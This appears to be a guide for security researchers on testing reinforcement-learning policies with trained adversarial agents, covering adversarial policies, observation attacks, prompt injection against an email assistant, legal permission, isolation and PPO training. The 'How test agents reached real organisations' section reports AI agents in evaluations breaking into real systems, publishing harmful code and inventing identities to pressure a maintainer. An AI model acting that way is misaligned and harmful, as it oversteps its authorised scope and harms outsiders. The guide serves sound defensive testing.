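# A guide for security researchers to testing reinforcement-learning systems with trained adversarial agents

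## What it means to test a learned policy with a trained opponent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour actions that earn more reward. Engineers have used this method to build Go programs stronger than any human player, controllers for robots and vehicles, and software agents based on language models. In adversarial testing with a trained agent, a tester uses the same method to train a second program against the finished system. The second program acts against the system many thousands of times and receives a reward whenever the system fails. If the training succeeds, the tester has a repeatable way to make the system fail, often one that ordinary use had not revealed.

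### Reinforcement learning in one small example

In Cart Pole, a standard exercise for such programs, a cart runs on a short track with a pole hinged to its top, and the program has to keep the pole upright. The *state* is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. At each step the program takes an *action*, a push to the left or right. It receives a *reward* of one point for every step the pole stays up. An *episode* is one run from a starting state until the pole falls or a time limit passes, say 500 steps.

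The *policy* is the rule that chooses the action, in practice usually a neural network. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

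The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most real systems do not receive the full state. Their policies act on *observations*, such as a car's camera images or a robot's joint sensor readings. Some attacks falsify the observations without changing the state.

### Why a good average can hide failures

Suppose a Cart Pole policy keeps the pole up for all 500 steps from almost every starting state, but drops it at once from one start in 10,000. Its average score is 499.95. Nobody who reads that figure will suspect a problem, and training will do little to fix it, because training raises the average score, which the bad state hardly affects. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also point out that every successful Cart Pole episode earns exactly the same reward, so a tester can't tell from the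 score which successes were close to failure.

In complicated tasks, some weak states are practically certain to exist. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) argues this for Go, where no computer can play perfectly. Such Go programs learn by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), which tends to expose the easy exploits and train them away. The weaknesses that survive are the ones that similar opponents do not happen to find.

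Random testing needs many episodes to find rare failures. A policy that fails with probability p per episode passes N random episodes in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To push that below 5%, a tester needs roughly N = 3/p episodes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid trained to stay standing. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a random test needed over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. When 50 versions of the humanoid were compared by random testing, 36 had no recorded failures, so the test could not rank them.

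Their alternative was to choose the starting positions using a predictor trained on records from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which had fallen more often. They ran the final agent from the starts the predictor rated most dangerous, and the median search found a fall after 33 episodes. This works only if the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures, and old records can mislead. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, re-ran 4,547 logged starts of a parking agent with its final version. They found that 71 recorded failures had become passes and 20 passes had become failures, and the failure rate had dropped from 2.6% to 1.4%. A tester should therefore run the version the owner means to deploy, and not rely on its training history.

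Random testing is still worth doing first. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares random testing with five guided methods, each given twelve hours on three tasks. On a simple hill-climbing car, which failed in about 1% of random episodes, random testing found 5,731 distinct crashes and the best guided method found 5,861. The counts were 8,026 and 11,945 on a two-legged walker, and 157 and 291 in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, though the guided method's count in CARLA varied a great deal between repeated runs. The driving agent was the least reliable of the three, with a random failure rate of 7.2%, but its episodes are slow, so twelve hours allowed about 2,400 random tests, compared with over 600,000 for the hill-climbing car. Random testing is therefore competitive when failures are fairly common and episodes run quickly.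 It loses ground if either condition is missing, and a well-trained system in a slow simulator meets neither.

All of these methods are limited in that the tester sets up the start of the episode and does not intervene afterward. Lin and colleagues require this to keep the scenario authentic. An opponent, however, acts throughout the episode, and each of its moves can depend on what the policy has just done. There are far too many possible move sequences to sample blindly, so testers use reinforcement learning to search them.

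### Three activities that share a vocabulary

A literature search that combines "reinforcement learning", "attack" and "penetration testing" will return work with quite different aims.

In one large body of work, researchers train agents to break into computer networks. Zennaro and Erdődi (2020), in *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, define penetration testing as an authorised, simulated attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. They train agents on hacking exercises in which the player must exploit a vulnerability to reach a hidden "flag". *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning suits penetration testing because a break-in is a chain of decisions with long-term consequences. Recent work includes *DYNAS* (2026), which applies hierarchical reinforcement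 learning to dynamic networks. In all this work the learned policy is the attacker, and the target is ordinary software that need not contain any machine learning.

Another line of research attacks a learned policy by altering its inputs. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, did this to policies that played four Atari games from screen images. They added to each image x a small disturbance

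η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the action the policy prefers, and J for a loss that grows as the network moves away from that action. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction of change that increases the loss for each pixel, and the attack moves each pixel by ε in that direction. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.001 was often enough to cut the score by half or more. The change was so small that it vanished when the image was converted back to the usual 256 brightness levels. A variant that concentrated the change in a few pixels drew a false ball in Pong, and the policy missed the real one. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alters what a team of agents observes to make them act unsafely, whereas earlier attacks mostly tried to lower their score.

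These attacks require an attacker who can write directly to the policy's input, and often nobody outside the system can. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian, who can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road but cannot change arbitrary pixels. The paper tests whether an attacker limited to ordinary actions in a shared environment can still defeat a policy. In one of its simulated robot games, the trained attacker won 86% of episodes against a policy that a normal opponent beat 47% of the time. Wang and colleagues later beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with a trained attacker that could only place stones or pass.

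This guide covers the third setting. The *target* is the learned policy under test, which many papers call the victim. The *attacker* is the agent that the tester trains to make the target fail, and papers call its learned behaviour an *adversarial policy*. The attacker does not need a physical body. When the target is an agent based on a language model, the environment they share includes web pages and messages that strangers can write. The corresponding attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in that text.

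The way an attacker was trained does not determine which kind of test a paper describes. *CIVA* (2026) describes an earlier method, PA-AD, whose attacker learns by reinforcement learning to minimise the target's return, but each of its "actions" is a small disturbance added to the target's observation. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) places that method and the work of Gleave and colleagues in a single history of attacks on policies. For a security researcher, what the attacker controls matters more than the shared training method, because it affects who could exploit a flaw. A flaw that requires write access to a camera feed is open to different attackers than one that any other road user could exploit.

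### Levels of access

What the tester may see of the target varies too. There are three usual levels.

| Access | What the tester can do | Who typically has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Act in the environment and see the target's actions | An outsider, such as a rival player or a customer of an online service |
| Grey-box | Also run the target's network on inputs of the tester's choice | The holder of a copy, for example of an open-source program |
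| White-box | Also read the network's weights and internal activations | The owner's own team |

In practice, the boundaries between types of access are less clear. Anyone who downloads an open-source program with its weights can read them, and so has white-box access. KataGo is available this way, but Wang and colleagues chose only to run its network. This made their result stronger, because it also applies to attackers who have a copy of a program but can't inspect its weights. Black-box access also varies in how many queries it allows. Gleave and colleagues assumed that the attacker could observe the target's actions without limit, but the operator of an online service can cap the number of queries. Any description of access should therefore include the number of permitted episodes.

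A policy's developers can hope to find a flaw in it sooner than an intruder would, because they generally have access to its internal activations and outsiders generally don't. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained attackers against 20 football-playing policies in a simulator. Some attackers saw only the game, while others also received the target's internal activations at every step. Those with the activations did as well after 5 million steps of training as the others did after 50 million. However, an attacker of this type needs the target's internals while it plays, so its success proves that a weakness exists, but not that an outsider could exploit it. To show that an outsider could, the tester has to repeat the attack with an outsider's access.

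Papers use the colour names inconsistently. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a later study of KataGo, uses "gray-box" as in the table, for an attacker who can run the network on any input but cannot see its weights or gradients. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) calls much the same power "black-box". Huang and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has no access to the target's network but has the training simulator and prepares the attack on a separately trained policy. Anyone writing a test agreement should list each permitted operation and treat the label as shorthand.

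### How the work differs from an ordinary penetration test

Like a conventional security test, a test of a learned policy with a trained opponent needs the owner's permission, a written scope and a report at the end. Schott and colleagues note that the word "attack" suggests malice, although an owner can use the same methods to assess the model's weaknesses.

In a conventional test, as Zennaro and Erdődi describe it, gathering information is often the bottleneck. The tester probes a server, works out what is running on it, and matches the findings against known types of vulnerability. A learned policy has no comparable catalogue of vulnerabilities. The opponent probes the policy during training, and the scarce resources are simulator time and computing power. Capturing a flag once is enough to show that a conventional attack works, but a policy that loses one episode may simply have been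 unlucky. The tester therefore has to report the policy's failure rate over many episodes, alongside its failure rate against ordinary opponents.

The greatest difference from conventional security testing is where the flaw lies. When a web server passes unchecked input to its database, the tester can identify the script and a developer can rewrite the line. In a learned policy, every line of code may be correct and the training program may have worked as intended, but the network's weights together produce faulty behaviour. It is still sensible to look for a conventional bug first, since a wrongly scaled sensor reading could produce the same symptoms. If there is none, the evidence consists of the exact version of the target, recordings of the failed episodes, and the attacker itself, which the owner can use to reproduce the failures. Repair usually means more training, which can be insufficient.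 KataGo remained vulnerable to the central weakness even after its developers had trained it against the attack.

A complete test runs through these stages:

1. Obtain written permission and agree on the scope, including the level of access.
2. Set up an isolated copy of the target, where a failure harms nobody.
3. Freeze the target, so that its weights stay fixed, and train the attacker against it.
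4. Measure the failure rate in fresh episodes and compare it with the rate against ordinary opponents.
5. Discard failures that the target could not have avoided, or that required powers no realistic adversary has.
6. Report the flaw privately to the owner.
7. After the repair, train a new attacker and test again.

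## Permission, scope and isolation before training starts

During training, an adversarial agent learns whatever works to raise its reward, including methods its designers never considered. If it reaches a server that belongs to a third party, it will carry on where a human penetration tester could stop, unless someone has built in that limit. Researchers therefore have to agree on the limits in writing with the system's owner, then build an environment that enforces them.

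### What to put in writing

The agreement should cover at least eight points. The sample entries below are for an invented case in which a company wants to test a language-model assistant that reads incoming email and books meetings.

| Point | Sample entry |
| --- | --- |
| Target version | Build 4.2, with file hash, standing instructions and tool list attached; no changes before 30 November |
| Interface | The attacker writes the body of test emails and sees the assistant's replies, nothing else |
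| Permitted goal | Make the assistant send one planted file to one test address |
| Query budget | 200,000 emails to an isolated copy; 200 to the live service, one every ten seconds |
| Affected third parties | Written consent from the model's supplier and the cloud host; no mail to real addresses |
| Data handling | Invented mail only; encrypted logs, deleted 90 days after the retest |
| Stop conditions | Any attempt to connect to an outside address; any real personal data in the logs; spending above $5,000 |
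| Contact | A named engineer and a deputy, reachable day and night, who can cut the network and the billing account |

A product name isn't enough to identify the target version, because a language-model agent's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, tools and filters, and a robot's depends on settings such as sensor calibration. A hash of the network's file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, lets the researchers and the owner confirm later which network failed. If the owner updates the target during training, the attacker will have trained against two different systems and the results will be hard to interpret.

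The permitted goal needs the most care because the tester will turn it into a reward. An attacker rewarded for making the assistant "misbehave" could succeed by getting the assistant to delete a customer's mail. If the goal is instead to make the assistant send a planted file to a test address, success is unambiguous and harms nobody. That reward still depends only on the result, so the agreement should also list forbidden methods, such as contacting real people or changing account settings, and the environment should block them.

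The stop conditions deliberately omit a successful attack. A test of a learned policy has to continue past the first success to measure how often the target fails. Many rules for security research require the tester to stop as soon as a flaw is evident, so the owner should explicitly agree to continued testing. The contact needs the technical means to halt the test without asking anyone else, since training runs continue through nights and weekends.

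### The legal position in the United States

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that class of device or service safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. The department also said that violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. It focused its resources on people who had no authorisation to use a computer at all, or who knowingly accessed a part that was closed to them, such as other users' email.

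These instructions are part of the Justice Manual, the handbook for federal prosecutors. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the conduct was good-faith research and that the person intended it to be. A tester can keep the dated agreement, the reward function and complete logs as evidence of both.

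The policy binds only federal prosecutors. Mondaq's legal commentary *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the change does not affect civil claims under the CFAA, so an owner who objects to a test can still sue. State laws also apply separately.

The phrase "security flaw or vulnerability" in the department's definition is hard to apply to tests of learned policies. It clearly covers hidden text that makes an email assistant forward private files, but it may not cover a Go program that loses to bizarre moves or a vehicle that brakes for no reason when another car weaves. In the last two cases, nobody has gained access to any data, and the software has run as its developers wrote it.

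HackerOne, a company through which organisations invite outside researchers to report flaws, has been asking the department to settle the matter. In a letter of April 2024, it argued that AI systems need testing for harms beyond security, such as discrimination and misinformation, and that the policy might not protect the people who do it (HackerOne, 2024). It repeated the request in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission to the White House science office in October 2025, and noted that the government had not yet extended the protection. When the company published its own framework in January 2026, its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy still "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne sells AI testing and so has a commercial interest in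 clearer permission, but the gap is also clear from the department's own wording.

### Terms of service

Even where prosecution is unlikely, a tester can break a contract. A provider's terms may forbid automated queries, copying the model, or training another model on its answers. Training an attacker through an ordinary customer account is likely to breach a ban on automated queries within minutes. A ban on copying can apply to a surrogate, the imitation of the target that some testers build when they cannot query the original freely.

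The usual penalty is loss of the account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* goes further, claiming that companies often block such research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. A suspension during a test also ruins the experiment, because the attacker loses its target before training is complete.

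Programmes that invite outside testing also restrict it, and permission to look for flaws does not in itself allow a tester to send millions of queries. According to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), part of a security-testing project's documentation, HackerOne's code of conduct makes each programme's automation rules binding. Under the code as the audit describes it, running an automated scanner where the owner has banned such tools is a violation however good the finding, excessive traffic counts as misuse, and a third offence brings a permanent ban. This is a second-hand reading, so a tester should check the current text of the code.

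An owner who wants the test can remove most of these doubts in a few sentences. GitHub, the software-hosting company, publishes wording that other owners could adapt. GitHub treats research that follows its bug bounty policy as "authorized" under the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (a copyright law that restricts bypassing technical protections) and state laws such as California's. It also grants a limited exemption from its own site policies.

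### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes the owner's permission central. *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* (Raywood, 2019) explains that a person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Good motives are no defence. Permission from someone entitled to give it removes an essential element of the offence, but only for the systems that person controls. The Act also covers unauthorised acts that create a significant risk of serious damage, if the person was reckless about that damage. A record of the isolation measures could therefore have legal as well as technical value.

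The government promised in December 2025 to write a defence for researchers into law. In May 2026 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, placed reform of the Act in a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The most detailed account of the plan comes from unnamed people briefed on it, whom The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* quoted later that month. They described a defence that would:

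- cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems;
- require the researcher to stop as soon as a vulnerability appeared;
- apply only to British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people held;
- require those people to do the work themselves.

A trained attacker would meet almost none of these conditions, because it does far more than scan, it has to continue after its first success, and a program carries out the work. The Record's sources also said the proposals did not account for AI tools that test systems autonomously. The Home Office replied that it was still refining the plan.

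No such defence appears to have become law by October 2026. Peers had tried to add one to a different measure, the Crime and Policing Bill, but withdrew their amendments, according to the CyberUp Campaign (2026), which lobbies for reform. A National Security (State Threats) Bill received Royal Assent on 8 July 2026. MI5 (2026), the domestic security service, welcomed its powers against people who act for hostile states but did not mention any protection for researchers in its statement. A tester in the UK should assume that only the owner's permission counts.

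Protection in the European Union varies by country. Portugal revised its cybercrime law in 2025, in the decree that put the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive into effect. Under the new rules, described in Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), researchers who act in good faith escape punishment on certain conditions, even without explicit permission. They may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They must not install malware or flood a service with traffic, and they must delete any data they obtained within ten days of the repair. The CyberUp campaign also lists Belgium, France, Germany and Malta among the countries that protect researchers, but it compiled the list to show that Britain was falling behind, and the conditions differ. The Portuguese rules concern vulnerabilities, so, as in the United States, there is a question of whether a behavioural failure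 counts. The ban on flooding a service is another reason not to train an attacker against one.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

A safe harbour is a system owner's public promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith within stated rules. HackerOne has offered organisations a standard safe harbour text for conventional security research since 2022. On 20 January 2026 it added the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which an organisation can adopt alone or with the older text (HackerOne, 2026).

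The older text covers the search for a "security flaw or vulnerability", the same phrase that the Justice Department uses. The new one, HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". That includes a Go program's blunder or a vehicle's needless stop, even if neither counts as a security flaw. An organisation that adopts the new text closes much of the gap that the Justice Department left, but only for its own systems.

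An adopter makes these commitments:

- It exempts good-faith AI research, on a limited basis, from any of its terms of service or acceptable-use rules that would get in the way.
- It will not sue the researcher or report them to the authorities, even for bypassing technical protections on the system in scope.
- If someone else sues, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and it has the information.

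The last commitment is the weakest. It amounts to a supporting statement, and the adopter does not undertake to pay for the researcher's defence.

The promise covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, and it does not bind third parties. This matters for language-model agents because they often combine parts from several companies. Suppose the company with the email assistant rents its language model from a supplier and runs the assistant on a cloud host's machines. The company can authorise attacks on its own instructions, tools and filters, but it cannot waive the supplier's ban on automated queries. It is also debatable whether the company "controls" a model that it reaches only through the supplier's interface. The tester should get the supplier's consent as well, or ask the owner for a version that runs on a model whose weights the owner holds.

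Adopting the safe harbour also does not change a programme's scope, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance. If the programme lists only a website, the AI agent behind it remains off limits even when the programme's page displays the safe-harbour badge. The adopter must also receive the research while the programme is active.

HackerOne's examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith include withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data, and duplicating an AI system to create a competing product. A surrogate built only for a test has a different purpose, but the text does not expressly permit it, and HackerOne tells researchers to ask before doing anything doubtful. HackerOne also recommends that owners not be able to withdraw protection retroactively or decide alone whether research was in good faith. The short statement that adopters publish contains neither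 point, so a careful tester will write both into the agreement.

Some AI companies have narrower arrangements. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and commissions their work. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. Running the thousands of episodes needed to estimate a failure rate might exceed that standard, since one recorded failure might be enough proof. A tester who wants to estimate the rate therefore needs specific permission beyond the public policy.

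### Why training belongs on a copy

Take 20 million interactions as a moderate requirement, within the range that Casper and colleagues used for their football-playing attackers. An interaction here is one action by the attacker and the target's response. If a live service answers ten a second without pause, the training takes

20,000,000 ÷ 10 = 2,000,000 seconds, and 2,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 23 days.

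That is for a single run, and testers usually do several because results vary with the random numbers used in training. Five runs in succession would take nearly four months. The owner would probably update the service in that time, so the target would no longer be frozen. Under a cap of 10,000 queries a day, even one run would take about five and a half years. On an isolated copy, the tester can run many simulations in parallel. At 2,000 interactions a second, the same 20 million take less than three hours.

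Ten requests a second would be negligible for a large service, but a small one can suffer long before it reaches its capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and requests that arrive at random, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the server can complete per second and λ is the number that arrive. With μ = 50 and λ = 35, a request takes 1/15 of a second on average. If a tester adds ten requests a second, λ rises to 45 and the average becomes 1/5 of a second. Every user now waits three times as long, although the server still has a tenth of its capacity to spare. The slowdown would last for all 23 days.

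Attacking a live system often creates a bigger problem than load, because the attack succeeds by making the system do something harmful. A successful attack on the email assistant sends a real file to someone, and one on a vehicle endangers anyone nearby. Some deployed systems also keep learning from their traffic, so the attacker's episodes could change the policy for everyone who uses them.

A copy may differ from the deployed system. For example, it might lack a filter that the owner runs on separate machines, or respond faster than the real service. Researchers can address this by training the agent on the copy and then, with separate permission, confirming the result in a short, harmless trial on the live system. Sending the 200 emails in the sample agreement, at one every ten seconds, takes about 33 minutes.

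### How test agents reached real organisations in 2026

In 2026, two organisations with experienced security staff discovered that agents in their tests had acted against outsiders. The agents were language models attempting hacking exercises and had not been trained to exploit a learned policy, but any tester of an AI agent could repeat the mistakes in the set-up.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The company found that in six of them a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another model published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 outside targets before it broke into one.

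The exercises took place in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed, although Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had no access. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search for the hidden item they had to find, and in one exercise the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Nobody checked every route to the internet before the tests or monitored the logs during them. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found it only in late July, in a review it began after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and reached the AI platform Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

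The false statement about internet access also did damage, because a model that has been told it is offline has reason to treat everything it finds as part of the exercise. The three models behaved differently as they found more evidence that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic found the last case somewhat encouraging but cautioned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It judged the episode closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' values. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and when it published the report it was still discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

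*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that about 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so these proportions are weak evidence of how either model would behave elsewhere. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

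Here, AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open so that the agents could download tools, and it had switched off the model developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. Both choices were common practice. AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without leaving the intended scope. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. The misleading instructions cannot fully explain the behaviour, since some agents left the intended scope even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

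The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when unusual outgoing traffic set off a general security alarm. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. No monitoring designed for the test had triggered this emergency procedure in the previous three days. AISI has since started building finer network controls and live monitoring, checking that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and requiring a justification whenever a test needs the internet.

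In AISI's report, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts the first agent had created. Runs that the testers had counted as separate trials were therefore not independent, so a success rate calculated from them would be misleading.

In October 2026 the British government announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were considering how to respond to autonomous-agent incidents like these, and that it would look at how organisations could report near misses. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarised the announcement and noted that the details had yet to be worked out.

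### Building the isolated environment

How much isolation a test needs depends on what the attacker and target can do. An attacker that plays Go can output only a point on the board or a pass, so a container with no network connection is enough. A language-model agent may be able to run commands, send messages and spend money. In a prompt-injection test, the target usually needs stricter confinement than the attacker, because the target holds the tools and the attack is meant to make it misuse them.

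The basic measure is to give the test machines no network route to any other system, including the owner's internal systems. AISI's agents never tried to break into its internal network, but they had an open connection to outside systems. The tester should download all tools and software packages beforehand and store them locally, which removes AISI's reason for leaving the connection open. If a test needs an outside service, a gateway can allow traffic only to that service's address.

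Someone then has to check, before training starts, that the barrier exists. They should try to connect to a tester-controlled outside server from every machine that either agent can use, and confirm that each attempt fails and raises an alarm. This check could have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular in a few minutes. The agents' instructions should also describe their situation truthfully and state which systems are in scope. Anthropic thinks such a statement would likely have prevented its incidents, but it is safer to follow AISI's conclusion that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so a single barrier may not be enough, even when someone has checked it.

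Everything inside the environment should be invented, including the accounts, messages, payment cards and people. It should contain no real passwords or access keys, because an agent that finds one can use it if the barrier fails. Invented company names also need care, since one fictional firm's name matched a real website. Internet naming standards reserve endings such as ".test" and ".example" for uses like this, and nobody can register a public website under them.

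Logs should record each observation and action, the version of the target, the random seed and every attempted connection. The tester should store them on a machine that neither agent can write to. An automatic monitor should read the logs during training and stop the run if any of the agreed stopping conditions occurs, because no person can follow thousands of interactions a second. Between episodes, the tester should restore the environment to a clean state so that nothing one agent leaves behind can help the next.

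A spending cap limits the cost of a programming error. At two cents per email, the 200,000 emails in the sample agreement cost $4,000, but an error that sends each one ten times would raise that to $40,000. The cap should be set in the billing account, where a fault in the training program cannot override it.

The trained attacker needs protection as soon as it begins to succeed, because its weights are a working exploit. Anyone who copies the file can use it against every deployed copy of the same target. The tester should encrypt the file, limit access to named people, log each use and agree with the target's owner on who keeps it after the test. Checkpoints saved during training need the same protection, since an attacker that wins only a third of its episodes can still do harm. Whether to publish any of them can be decided at the reporting stage.

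## Training an attacker against a frozen target

Once an isolated copy of the target is running, the tester can freeze it and start training the attacker. As long as the target doesn't change, the two-player game becomes a single-player problem, so the tester can use standard reinforcement learning.

### How a two-player game becomes a one-player problem

Suppose a target plays rock-paper-scissors with a fixed policy of rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. A win scores +1 and a loss −1. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so an attacker who plays paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points a round. Rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The attacker should therefore play paper every time. Because the target is frozen, it can't switch to scissors in response, as a learning opponent soon would.

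Gleave and colleagues apply the same reasoning to games with long sequences of moves. In state s the attacker chooses an action a_α and the target chooses a_v. The game's transition function T(s′ | s, a_α, a_v) gives the probability that the next state is s′. A frozen target always draws its action from the same distribution, π_v(a_v | s). Averaging over the target's possible actions gives a transition function that depends only on what the attacker does:

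T_α(s′ | s, a_α) = Σ π_v(a_v | s) · T(s′ | s, a_α, a_v)

The sum runs over all values of a_v. The attacker's reward absorbs the target in the same way:

R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_v, s′), with a_v drawn from π_v(· | s)

The attacker then looks for the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum

R′_α(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR′_α(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R′_α(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where a₀, a₁ and so on are its own actions. The target has become part of the environment, like gravity or the floor. The attacker doesn't know T_α, even if it knows every rule of the game, because the rules do not include the target's habits. It has to discover those by playing.

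Some targets have a memory that carries information from one step to the next. The state s must then include the memory's contents. A black-box attacker cannot see them, so it has to act on incomplete information.

Assuming a frozen target is also fairly realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then fix its weights. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that even a games company that retrains its program cannot do so after every match, because retraining takes many episodes and can make the program play worse against ordinary opponents.

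### The training loop

The tester first loads the target exactly as the owner deploys it, including any scaling of its inputs, and plays it against ordinary opponents. If it performs worse than the owner reported, the copy is probably faulty, and an attacker would learn to exploit the fault. These games also provide the baseline for later comparison.

The next choice is the reward. Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker a positive reward at the end of an episode if it won, a negative one if it lost or tied, and nothing before then. This reward matches the goal exactly, but it gives little guidance during the episode, and discounting weakens it further. With their discount factor γ of 0.99, a win after 100 steps is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of an immediate win, and a win after 300 steps about 0.05. In long episodes the tester may need a γ closer to 1, or some intermediate rewards. Casper and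 colleagues gave their football players 1 point for a goal, −1 for conceding one, and 0.1 for each tenth of the field they moved the ball forward. Intermediate rewards usually speed up learning, but an attacker can also learn to collect them without ever causing a failure. Language-model agents often provide no usable reward, a problem that a later section covers.

The attacker starts by playing more or less at random. Gleave and colleagues ran eight copies of the game in parallel and collected 16,384 steps before each update.

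They updated the attacker with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. It trains the policy together with a second network that estimates the value V(s), the return the attacker can expect from state s. The estimate shows whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In its simplest form, this *advantage* is

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward the attacker received and s′ the state that followed. If A is positive, the attacker should choose the action more often. The danger is a change that goes too far, since the recorded episodes come from the old policy and are a poor guide to what a very different one would achieve. PPO therefore computes the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s), and maximises the average of

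min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Gleave and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.10. Raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.12 if the action worked out well, and lowering it helps only down to 0.08 if the action worked out badly. The attacker then plays a new batch of episodes with the updated policy, and the cycle repeats. Gleave and colleagues stopped after 20 million steps, or about 1,220 batches, because further training brought little improvement. One run took about eight hours on four processor cores.

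Because results vary between runs, the tester should repeat the whole run with several random seeds and keep the most successful attacker. Part of that attacker's lead will be luck, so the tester should measure its success rate again in episodes that were not used to select it.

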